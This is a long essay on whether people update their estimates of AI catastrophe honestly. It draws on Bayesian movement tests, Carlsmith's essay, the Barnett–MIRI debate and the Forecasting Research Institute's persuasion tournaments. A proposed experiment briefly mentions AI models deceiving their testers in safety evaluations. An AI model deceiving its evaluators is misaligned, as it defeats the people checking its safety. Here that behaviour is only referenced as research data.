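Watching more people helps only if they respond to different news. Suppose a hundred people would all move their estimates to 50% after the same event, which has a 20% chance of happening. Then either everyone moves or nobody does, and the hundred records provide about as much evidence as one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, after millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction. Any rise in public fear that week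 counts as roughly one observation. The rise could also be reasonable, since the researchers' worry was evidence to people who hadn't known about it, though it would be more suspicious in somebody who had known for years.

The martingale property also concerns Alice's own expectations, which may be badly wrong. If her theory of AI progress is mistaken, she can be honestly surprised in the same direction several times. Records of how beliefs changed can be examined only in futures where people survive. In those futures, an honest person's p(doom) for a fixed date has to fall on average, so a fall among people concerned about AI risk wouldn't show that they had exaggerated.

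Unmotivated habits can also look like bias. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Suppose reassurance about AI mostly comes as uneventful weeks, while bad news comes as an occasional serious incident. Someone with this habit but no preference about what to believe would overreact to the quiet weeks, underreact to the incidents, and look complacent.

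### Movement and uncertainty

Given enough independent records, a researcher can look for people who change their minds more than they learn. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define the movement of a belief as the sum of its squared changes. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when a person is sure. For one change, from p to p′:

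movement − fall in uncertainty = (p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

By the martingale property, p′ equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages to zero. A Bayesian's expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in her uncertainty, whatever evidence she sees.

In one of their examples, a person tosses two fair coins and tracks her belief that both will be heads. She starts at 25%, where her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, she moves to 50% and then to either zero or 100%, and the total movement is 5/16 in both cases. If the first toss is tails, she drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. The average movement over the four equally likely sequences is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

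Alice at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09, so she should expect a total movement of 0.09 before the question is settled. If a frightening month takes her to 40% and a calm one brings her back to 10%, she has already moved 0.18 and is no more certain than before. By itself, this is very weak evidence that she overreacts. By Augenblick and Rabin's bound, a single record that starts at 10% would need a movement of more than 1.64 to rule out Bayesian updating at the 5% level, so Alice would have to make that round trip ten times. No single record can show that someone moves too little, because some honest people learn only in tiny steps.

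Pooling records makes the test much stronger. When Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Researchers studying p(doom) should therefore expect some excess movement even from people with no stake in the answer, and more if their estimates are partly noise.

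However, beliefs can move too much without being motivated. The test detects drift back towards 50%, which neglecting one's earlier evidence would produce. Augenblick and Rabin note in a footnote that a researcher could look for motivated beliefs by checking instead for drift towards the number a person is thought to favour. The researcher would first have to know that number. Somebody who never reads the other side's arguments would also pass the test, because her record looks like that of an honest person who received less news.

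### Carlsmith on predictable worry

Carlsmith, who had written a long report on AI risk while working at Open Philanthropy, applied the martingale property to his own beliefs in a 2023 essay. He had noticed that people who weren't worried about AI became much more worried when they used a new model such as GPT-4. This makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they had expected it to be about that good, they should have been just as worried beforehand.

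He imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then years away, will be "scary smart". She would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her p(doom) today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But when asked, she says 10%, because the danger doesn't feel real yet. He thinks this happens because people can accept a claim about the future without feeling it, just as they know they will die but are still shocked by a terminal diagnosis.

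He gives his own record as a case. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. That implies a probability of catastrophe, if such AI is built, of about 8%:

5% = 65% × 7.7%

He soon realised that he would be far more frightened than that if he were actually facing such machines, and he more than doubled his estimate. By the rule above, he should have thought a doubling less than 50% likely. Becoming certain that advanced AI was coming would have raised his estimate only to 7.7%, so the rest of the increase had to come from thinking the AI would be more dangerous.

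It can be reasonable to ignore a fear you expect to feel later. Someone with a flying phobia knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once she is on the plane, and she is right to ignore this when booking. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self more than his present self, because he will have seen more evidence by then. A sceptic could fairly ignore the fear she expects to feel about AI, provided she would also dismiss it when it came.

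A person can expect to grow more worried about AI and still consistently hold a low estimate of the risk. In an example Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there isn't, you will pass a sign saying so. You will probably not pass a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. Someone who expects powerful AI, and thinks it has a small chance of being deadly, can likewise expect to get somewhat more worried as it approaches. But the rise is limited. In the boat, the absence of a sign only justifies going from 8% to 10%. Someone who goes to 50% has also raised her estimate of the chance that a waterfall would be big enough to kill her.

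Both sides can break these rules. A sceptic who says she will worry when experts do, or when a leading journal publishes the argument, should ask how likely that is and raise her estimate now. Carlsmith recalls hearing a worried researcher say in 2018, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." That is incoherent, because if finding deception in an AI system would raise your p(doom), looking hard for it and finding none has to lower it.

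He doesn't want people to defend an old number for the sake of consistency, though. If it was too low or too high, he says, they should say "oops". This is good advice, but it makes the records harder to interpret, because a sudden jump in someone's p(doom) could come from a new bias or from correcting an old one.

### Whether chatbots should have reassured the concerned

Large language models gave people worried about AI risk a possible reason to worry less. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had often written about how hard it would be to specify what people want. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, a man wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and the genie gets her out in a way that kills her. But GPT-4 usually does what its users mean. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's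 researchers should therefore think their problem is easier than they once thought.

Barnett distinguishes between describing human values and making an AI care about them. He says that MIRI used to call both difficult, and that GPT-4 represents good progress on the first because it can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He cites a 2016 paper in which MIRI's Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares also called the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron, a "pretty realistic" picture of AI.

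In Barnett's summary, which he admits is a caricature, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger reply that they always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, and that nearly all of the difficulty lies in making it care. Soares had written that most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early. Some reviewers of Barnett's post report that Yudkowsky has since added a disclaimer to the genie parable and reads it as a point about how much information it takes to describe human values, but they don't believe him.

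How much a concession should lower someone's p(doom) depends on what they believed before. Suppose that in 2016 Dana thinks catastrophe will follow if developers fail either to describe human values or to make an AI care about them. She gives them a 50% chance of failing at the description and, independently, an 80% chance of failing to make the AI care. The chance that they succeed at both is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, so her p(doom) is 90%. If GPT-4 convinces her that the description is no longer a problem, her p(doom) should fall to 80%. If she had always thought the description was easy, she would have started at 80% and should stay there.

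The passages Barnett quotes are good evidence that MIRI once described both tasks as hard, so some reduction in its researchers' p(doom) seems due. We can't tell how large it should be, because nobody at MIRI had written down how much weight each task carried. Saying "that was never the hard part" protects a high estimate, but people would also say it if it were true. The same goes for a sceptic who once predicted that language models would stall and now says that ability was never the issue. Barnett offered to bet that AI systems would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do, but MIRI's researchers could agree with him without lowering their p(doom).

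A year later Barnett hadn't changed his mind about the argument, but he regretted writing so carelessly that people misread it. One reviewer thought his confrontational tone had helped prevent progress. Publicly demanding that people update their beliefs also gives them a reason to resist.

### Whether forecasters moved after underestimating progress

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did in the 2022 tournament, so their later forecasts show whether people with low expectations respond to unwelcome results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer. Panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture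 at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The expert and superforecaster figures cover the same 264 people in both surveys, so new recruits can't explain the change. Superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far as experts, which counts against the idea that they ignore evidence of progress. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Still, over the same nine months, 74% of the 264 stayed within one level of their old rating, 15% rose by more than a level, and 11% became less impressed and fell by more than a level.

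Superforecasters may still have updated too little. The research organisation METR measures the longest software tasks that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median superforecaster expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so four-fifths of the expected progress had happened within 18 days. Progress on this measure comes in jumps, so a single jump is weak evidence, but it is in the same direction as the errors of 2022.

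None of this shows that the superforecasters changed their minds about danger. A technology as important as agriculture could be wonderful, and 69.8% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, as did 57.5% of experts. Carlsmith's way of splitting the estimate helps here:

p(doom by a date) = P(powerful AI by that date) × P(doom if it arrives)

A sceptic might give powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2070 and a 2% chance of causing doom if it did, which makes her p(doom) 1%. If recent progress convinces her that arrival is 90% likely, her p(doom) should rise to 1.8%. Anyone who saw only that number would think she had barely changed her mind, even though she had fully admitted her mistake about the pace. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophe separately in the next survey. Repeating that question with the same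 people would show whether their views on danger also change.

### Revised dates among the concerned

The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in 2025. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), its researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic moved their expected dates for artificial general intelligence later during 2025. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines since then.

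People who only ever moved the date earlier would look suspicious. These forecasters moved away from their own famous scenario when doing so must have been a little embarrassing, which is some evidence that they respond to unwelcome news. It doesn't show that they weighed news in each direction properly.

The movement test can't settle that, because it works on probabilities. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so a change of 0.3 is always large. A date has no such scale, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of revised expected values, however erratic, could be likely for some Bayesian. To judge a revision, an observer has to know how uncertain the forecaster was. According to a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the middle 80% of Kokotajlo's distribution in one set of forecasts for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's ran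 from 2028 to 2165. A revision of two or three years is tiny compared with those ranges of 168 and 137 years.

AI Futures has also changed the model that produces its dates, so part of a revision may not come from news. The visualisation adds its own errors because its author grouped the forecasts into four periods and sometimes had to guess the forecasters' ranges.

People arguing in public also confuse when powerful AI will arrive with how dangerous it will be. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. Garrison Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian translation of his article for MIT Technology Review, that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, then said the predictions of doom had been wrong. A White House colleague said much the same about the idea that general AI was imminent. A disappointing release is some evidence that powerful AI will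 come later, but very little evidence about whether it would be safe. The article's headline calls the pessimists unshaken, but staying unshaken should count against them only if a brilliant GPT-5 would have made them more worried.

Some sceptics can't fail this kind of test because they give no probability. Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their 2024 essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that current estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. This is consistent, since their claim is about method and two years of progress in AI needn't affect it. But a person who declines to state a probability leaves no record of how she responds to evidence, just as someone whose theory predicts no warning signs gives others no predicted signs to check.

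### A proposal for testing motives on AI questions

Thaler's design avoids most of these problems because a Bayesian would learn nothing from its messages, so nobody has to decide how strong the news is. The proposal below adapts the design to AI, which no published study seems to have tried.

Researchers would recruit people who had already stated a p(doom) for the same outcome and date, for example a hundred at 20% or more and a hundred at 1% or less. Participants would answer questions with known numerical answers that few people remember. Some would concern capability, such as the length of task that METR reported for Mythos in May 2026. Others would concern danger, such as how often a named model deceived its testers in a published safety evaluation. A few would be neutral, such as the year an obscure software company was founded.

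As in the original experiment, each participant would state a median guess, then read that the true answer was higher or lower, and rate how likely the message was to come from the truthful source. On the danger questions, the main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Concerned people trust more | Sceptics trust more |
|---|---|---|
| No motivated reasoning | Neither message | Neither message |
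| People want comfort | The reassuring message | The reassuring message |
| People want to have been right | The alarming message | The reassuring message |
| People are drawn to alarm | The alarming message | The alarming message |

A sceptic's trust in reassurance could come from fear or from loyalty, so the researchers need data from the concerned participants to distinguish the two. On the capability questions, they would have to ask each person beforehand which answer that person would like. A sceptic who thinks AI is overrated will want a low number, while one who expects it to be powerful and harmless may want a high one.

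If a hundred people each answered nine questions, and their responses varied about as much as those in Thaler's political study, the standard error would be about 1.9 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a gap as large as the 9-point partisan gap he found.

Specialists are the hardest people to test this way because they may remember the answers, and could then learn something real about a message's source from the message itself. The researchers could ask for a range as well as a median and leave out any question on which someone was nearly certain. They would also have to give everyone the correct answers at the end. Even a clear result would show only how people treat new reports about AI, and would miss any bias that shaped their p(doom) years ago.

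## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Someone who responds fairly to a single message may still avoid the best arguments against her view. A persuasion tournament makes those arguments harder to avoid, because it puts people who disagree on the same team and offers them money for explanations that change or improve one another's forecasts. The best known is the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its participants underestimated AI progress.

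The organisers expected argument to bring the estimates together. But according to a post Avital Morris wrote with the Institute, participants disagreed about extinction caused by AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. Motivated reasoning could produce that result, but so could several kinds of honest disagreement.

### Stages and prizes

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. She has probably swapped the two numbers, because her table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions. The experts worked on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and about 30 specialised in AI.

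*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the tournament's organisers, an economist, who describes its four stages. Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams, so the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could change its own. Participants had to explain their numbers at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words.

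The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. All participants forecast both, along with a selection of shorter-run questions. They could win money for accuracy on questions that would be settled soon, and for explanations that other people found persuasive. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts.

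### How reciprocal scoring works

Waiting until 2100 to award prizes would be impractical, so on each long-range question participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would forecast. Participants received a higher reciprocal score the closer their predictions were.

Suppose Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 20%, and predicts a median of 8% among the experts and 2% among the superforecasters. Bob's own estimate is 0.1%, and he predicts medians of 2% and 0.3%. The actual medians were 3% and 0.38%. If the score is the sum of the errors, Alice is off by 5 + 1.62 = 6.62 percentage points and Bob by 1 + 0.08 = 1.08, so Bob wins.

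Alice could have beaten him by predicting 3% and 0.4% while keeping her own estimate at 20%. Her score depends on how well she predicts other people's opinions, so she has no reason to misstate her p(doom). She also has little reason to make it more accurate, except that studying the arguments may help her predict how others will judge them.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed a stricter version in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. An organiser randomly splits a pool of very accurate forecasters into two teams and asks each team to predict the other's median. Random assignment makes the teams alike, so the best way to predict the other team's answer should be to work out the right answer yourself. But if everyone expects everyone else to write 1% without thinking, writing 1% also scores well. Karger and colleagues therefore want ground rules that discourage collusion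 and lazy guessing, and they advise treating the scores cautiously, as a proxy for accuracy. Like self-resolving markets, the method can't correct a bias that both teams share.

### The final estimates

These are the median forecasts at the end of the tournament:

| | AI extinction by 2030 | AI extinction by 2050 | AI extinction by 2100 | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
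| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 12% |

The experts put the odds of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active participants and despite payments for persuading others.

Rodriguez and Harris report that experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't simply more pessimistic about everything. The two groups also disagreed little about the technology. The experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060, and they expected an AI system to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 and 2050, respectively.

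The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about AI's effect on the economy. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Most people would presumably welcome such growth, so a preference for alarming predictions doesn't explain why the experts thought it so much more likely. Being drawn to the idea that AI is momentous would explain it, but so would honestly believing that it is.

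People who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risk. Someone who has built a career on the dangers of AI has no obvious reason to exaggerate the risk of nuclear war, so this pattern fits a sincere belief that the world is fragile better than a motive specific to AI. However, someone drawn to catastrophes in general would give the same answers.

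The people with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. Hadshar reports that in the top fifth of each group, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five experts. If people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting the world, those figures deserve more weight than the full medians. But superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting experts' answers. Their advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. People also tend to guess others' opinions from their own. Since the medians were low, this would have improved the scores of people whose own estimates were low.

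### Forecasting without feedback

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of the deadlock that does involve bias in the organisers' journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They argue that the failure to persuade would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians who weighed the evidence patiently. It is less puzzling if they had limited rationality and looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they were less likely to be embarrassed. Someone who forecasts next year's election this way could soon be embarrassed by the result, but a forecaster is unlikely to live to see whether a prediction about 2100 was right.

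Karger and colleagues support this with two observations. The participants who argued most strongly that AI is dangerous made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The contrast between these people's long-range and short-range forecasts counts against the accusation that they exaggerate by habit, because they should then have exaggerated about the next two years as well. It is weaker evidence for confirmation seeking, because their theory of the danger predicts the same contrast. Someone who thinks AI becomes deadly only once it can outwit humanity, and who expects such AI in the 2040s, should make unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Morris concludes more modestly from the agreement on short-run questions that some of those questions were poor predictors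 of the long-run risk.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the feedback forecasters expect while keeping the date the same. The organisers could ask everyone about events in 2035 and tell a random half, before they read anything, that their forecasts will be published under their names and scored. If the prospect of embarrassment restrains bias, that half should give less extreme answers than the others. If the extreme answers come from a theory about when AI becomes dangerous, the two halves should answer similarly.

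People can also overestimate how many others agree with them without any motivated reasoning. If Alice finds the arguments for a 20% risk convincing, she has some reason to expect other intelligent people to find them convincing too. She will then overestimate the median whenever her own estimate is above it. Sceptics who reason the same way will guess too low, but their errors will look smaller because nobody can underestimate a median of 0.38% by more than 0.38 percentage points, while overestimates can be much larger. A fair comparison would measure both sides' errors as ratios of odds.

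### Aumann's theorem

People sometimes treat any lasting disagreement as a sign that somebody is being unreasonable. The theoretical basis for this is a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two Bayesians have the same prior, and their probabilities for a claim are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the two probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

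Suppose Alice and Bob both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Alice finds evidence that triples her odds, which takes her to 25%. Bob finds separate evidence that halves his, which takes him to 5.3%. They then tell each other their new numbers and nothing else. Bob knows that Alice started at 10%, so he can work out that her evidence was worth a factor of 3. Alice can likewise work out that his was worth a factor of one half. Each now applies both factors:

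1/9 × 3 × 1/2 = 1/6

These are odds of 1 to 6, so both arrive at 14.3% without having described any evidence.

Now suppose Bob had started at 1%. The same two pieces of evidence take Alice to 14.3% and Bob to only 1.5%. Her odds are 11 times his both before and after they talk. Any further evidence they interpret the same way will multiply both sets of odds by the same factor, so the ratio will not change. The percentages will converge only if the evidence becomes strong enough to settle the question.

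In the tournament, an argument that doubled everyone's odds would have raised the experts' estimate from 3% to 5.8% and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to 0.76%. The gap would have grown from 2.6 percentage points to 5.1, even though everyone had learned the same thing and responded correctly. Failure to converge therefore shows little about whether either group's reasoning was motivated unless the two groups started with the same prior, and it is hard to see why they would have for an unprecedented event. Whether rational people must share a prior is disputed.

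The theorem also requires each person to trust the other's reasoning. If Alice and Bob each suspect that the other's number comes partly from motivated reasoning, each will discount it. Suspicions of bias can thus keep two unbiased people disagreeing.

Different priors explain why the groups stayed apart, but not why so few individuals changed their estimates. A good new argument should change someone's estimate, whatever their prior. Either the arguments weren't new, or participants didn't take them in or gave them too little weight.

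### Familiar arguments and tired participants

An employee commenting in a personal capacity under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement said that most experts had formed their views carefully before the tournament began. An AI specialist who has heard for years that the technology is overhyped learns nothing from hearing it again, and so has no reason to change their view. This is a weaker defence of the superforecasters, because many of them were hearing the arguments about extinction for the first time.

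The experts had also partly selected themselves. People who think a danger is large are more likely to study it, and then to volunteer for a long argument about it. According to the tournament's report, as quoted by commenters under the announcement, 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, among whom worry about AI is common. Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 put the risk at 20% and 900 put it at 1%. If 30% of the worried group and 2% of the others volunteer, the sample contains 30 worried people and 18 unworried ones. Its median is 20%, against 1% for the whole field, even though nobody has reasoned badly. But attending meetups could also make people loyal to a side, and that loyalty is the motive with the best experimental support. The 42% is therefore compatible with both self-selection and motivated reasoning.

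Many participants never had the prolonged argument that the design intended. One commenter gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. A participant recalled that a single forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes, and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the subject. He had about a dozen teammates, mostly with anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads could support such an argument, and wanted to set up calls to examine people's assumptions. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

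Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most of the others, wrote an account that Scott Alexander quotes on his blog Astral Codex Ten. McCluskey thought the tournament spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the usual hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with a man who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the man came to think the problem might be solvable.

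That man had responded to an argument, but his p(doom) may hardly have changed, because McCluskey suspected he had several similar doubts that he never described. Suppose he thought AI would have to overcome five independent obstacles before it could be dangerous, and gave each a 30% chance of being overcome. The chance of overcoming all five would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If an argument then raised one of the five to 60%, the total would rise to 0.49%. Someone looking only at the total would see a rise of about a quarter of a percentage point, even though he had changed his mind substantially about one obstacle.

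Low effort can't be the whole explanation, since the most active participants also kept their estimates. But they may have been active because they cared most about the subject and held the firmest views. The Institute tried a smaller, more intensive format in 2023, partly to learn whether the method was at fault.

### Alexander on the incentives

Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, so the results were awkward for him. In the same Astral Codex Ten post, he considers whether bad incentives could explain them away. Readers had suggested that superforecasters, who are used to being paid for accuracy, would tend to give low estimates because nobody can be rewarded for predicting the end of the world. Experts might have been protecting their prestige without realising it.

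The worry about payment would be serious in an ordinary tournament. Suppose the organisers fined each forecaster $1,000 × −ln(1 − p) in 2100, where p is her forecast probability of extinction. This is the usual logarithmic scoring rule for an event that didn't happen. The rule also sets a fine for when the event does happen, but nobody could collect it after extinction. A forecaster would lose about $30 for having said 3%, about $4 for 0.38% and nothing for zero, so she would do best to say zero however likely she thought extinction was.

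Alexander replies that the tournament mostly paid for persuasive arguments, predictions of intermediate events and predictions of what others would say. This answers the point about payment, but the prizes create other pressures. A prize for persuasion may go to the better advocate. A prize for guessing the median forecast encourages people to think about it, and their own forecasts may drift towards it.

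He also argues that at some point one has to trust reasonable people with good track records to give their honest impressions. That addresses the worry that participants misreported their beliefs, but not the worry about motivated reasoning, because motivated reasoners also report their honest impressions.

He also argues that the probabilities were too low for anyone to bother adjusting them for money or credit. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour a forecast of 0.38% over one of 3% by a likelihood ratio of only 99.62/97, or about 1.03. He is right that the final outcome would earn forecasters little credit, but they could also gain credit from their colleagues in 2022, when an expert who said 0.38% or a superforecaster who said 20% would have stood out at once.

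Alexander concludes that the incentives weren't the problem and that the disagreement is real. He then asks whether he should defer to the forecasters. He found their arguments, as McCluskey reported them, no better than the ones he already rejected, but he still lowered his estimate to 20–25%. That cut his odds by about 40%, so he did update somewhat on news that went against his view. He jokes that in staying far above the superforecasters and experts he was following their example, since they had refused to update on each other.

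Judging a group's conclusion by its arguments is reasonable when the arguments really are weak. It also lets a motivated reasoner dismiss an unwelcome conclusion, since the arguments for it tend to look weak to him. Alexander's reaction could reflect either weak arguments or motivated reasoning, and so could that of a superforecaster who read the experts' case and stayed at 0.38%.

### The same charge against the superforecasters

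If people seek confirmation when nothing will correct them, that bias should affect low forecasts for 2100 as much as high ones. A sceptic is even safer from embarrassment than a worried forecaster, because only human extinction would prove her wrong, and nobody would then be left to point it out. She may also want to defend the reliance on historical frequencies that has won her earlier tournaments.

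Whether her forecast counts as "extreme" depends on the scale. In percentage points, only high estimates of extinction can be far from the middle of the group, so a test that uses this scale will find extreme forecasts only among concerned forecasters. In log-odds, an estimate of 0.001% is as far below 1% as an estimate of 91% is above it.

It is also harder to excuse the superforecasters' failure to move by saying that they already knew the arguments. But they had less reason to expect a large move. By the rule for honest updating, a person at 0.38% should give herself at most a 13% chance (0.38/3) of ever reaching the experts' 3%, so most honest superforecasters would never get there. The rule doesn't explain why an honest expert would never fall to 0.38%, because someone at 3% can expect reassurance most of the time, provided that the rare alarming discovery would raise her estimate a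 lot.

Participants' answers to related questions might also reveal a bias, because they have to fit together. The chance of extinction from AI by 2100 can't be lower than the chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 multiplied by the chance of extinction if that happens:

P(extinction) ≥ P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction, given AGI by 2070)

Hadshar gives the figures for people who answered a survey after the tournament. The superforecasters among them had put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.225%, and gave 1% assuming AGI by 2070. These estimates are consistent only if the probability of AGI by 2070 is at most 22.5%. The experts' estimates were 2% and 6%, so the limit for them is 33%. But the superforecasters had expected advanced AI by 2060 and the experts by 2046, which suggests that both groups thought AGI by 2070 more likely than not. On this reading, both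 understated the risk their own beliefs implied, the superforecasters by a factor of at least 2.2 and the experts by at least 1.5.

This comparison is too loose to show motivated reasoning in either group. The definitions of AGI and advanced AI differed, and group medians needn't follow a rule that applies to each person's answers. The survey also asked about "human extinction" without requiring AI to cause it. The answers of 1% and 6% are the same as the two groups' medians for extinction from any cause, so people may have been answering that broader question. Future organisers could ask each person for all three probabilities under a single definition and check whether the errors favour that person's existing view.

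Some evidence counts against the idea that superforecasters were avoiding a frightening thought. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share. We might expect someone in denial about a danger to ignore it rather than fund work on it. But the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first when they divided an imaginary $50 billion after the tournament, assuming nobody else was spending anything.

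The tournament also makes it less likely that participants were posing or guessing at random. Usernames were mostly anonymous, so participants had little to gain from posing, at least if their teammates didn't know them. Random guesses should have changed over the four months, though people can keep a guess stable by remembering it. The public's answers were much less robust. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that, in a separate survey, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the Institute thought the tournament's participants would have been less susceptible to this effect, but hadn't tested it on them.

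The organisers couldn't separate motives from priors, because they neither measured nor varied what participants wanted to be true. The people with the most to lose from a low estimate, professionally and socially, had mostly started with a high one, and the reverse holds for the superforecasters. Accuracy hasn't helped distinguish these explanations so far, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between success on the early questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The most informative participants would be those whose interests and opinions conflict, such as an AI safety researcher with a p(doom) of 0.1% or a superforecaster like McCluskey. If motive drives the resistance to persuasion, the researcher should be unusually open to arguments for a higher number, and McCluskey to arguments for a lower one.

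## Smaller studies of whether arguments change estimates of AI risk

Critics of the 2022 tournament said that its participants had too little time to take in the case for AI risk, and that too few of them could argue it well. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants spent eight weeks considering each other's arguments, and that the two groups ended almost as far apart as they began.

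### Eight weeks of argument

Each sceptic had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organisers found the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through a wider search among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The organisers expected each concerned participant to put the risk above 10%.

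The Institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. All participants argued on a private forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, whose view they had to summarise. The sceptics therefore spent much longer on the case for concern than the concerned participants did on the case against it.

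Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

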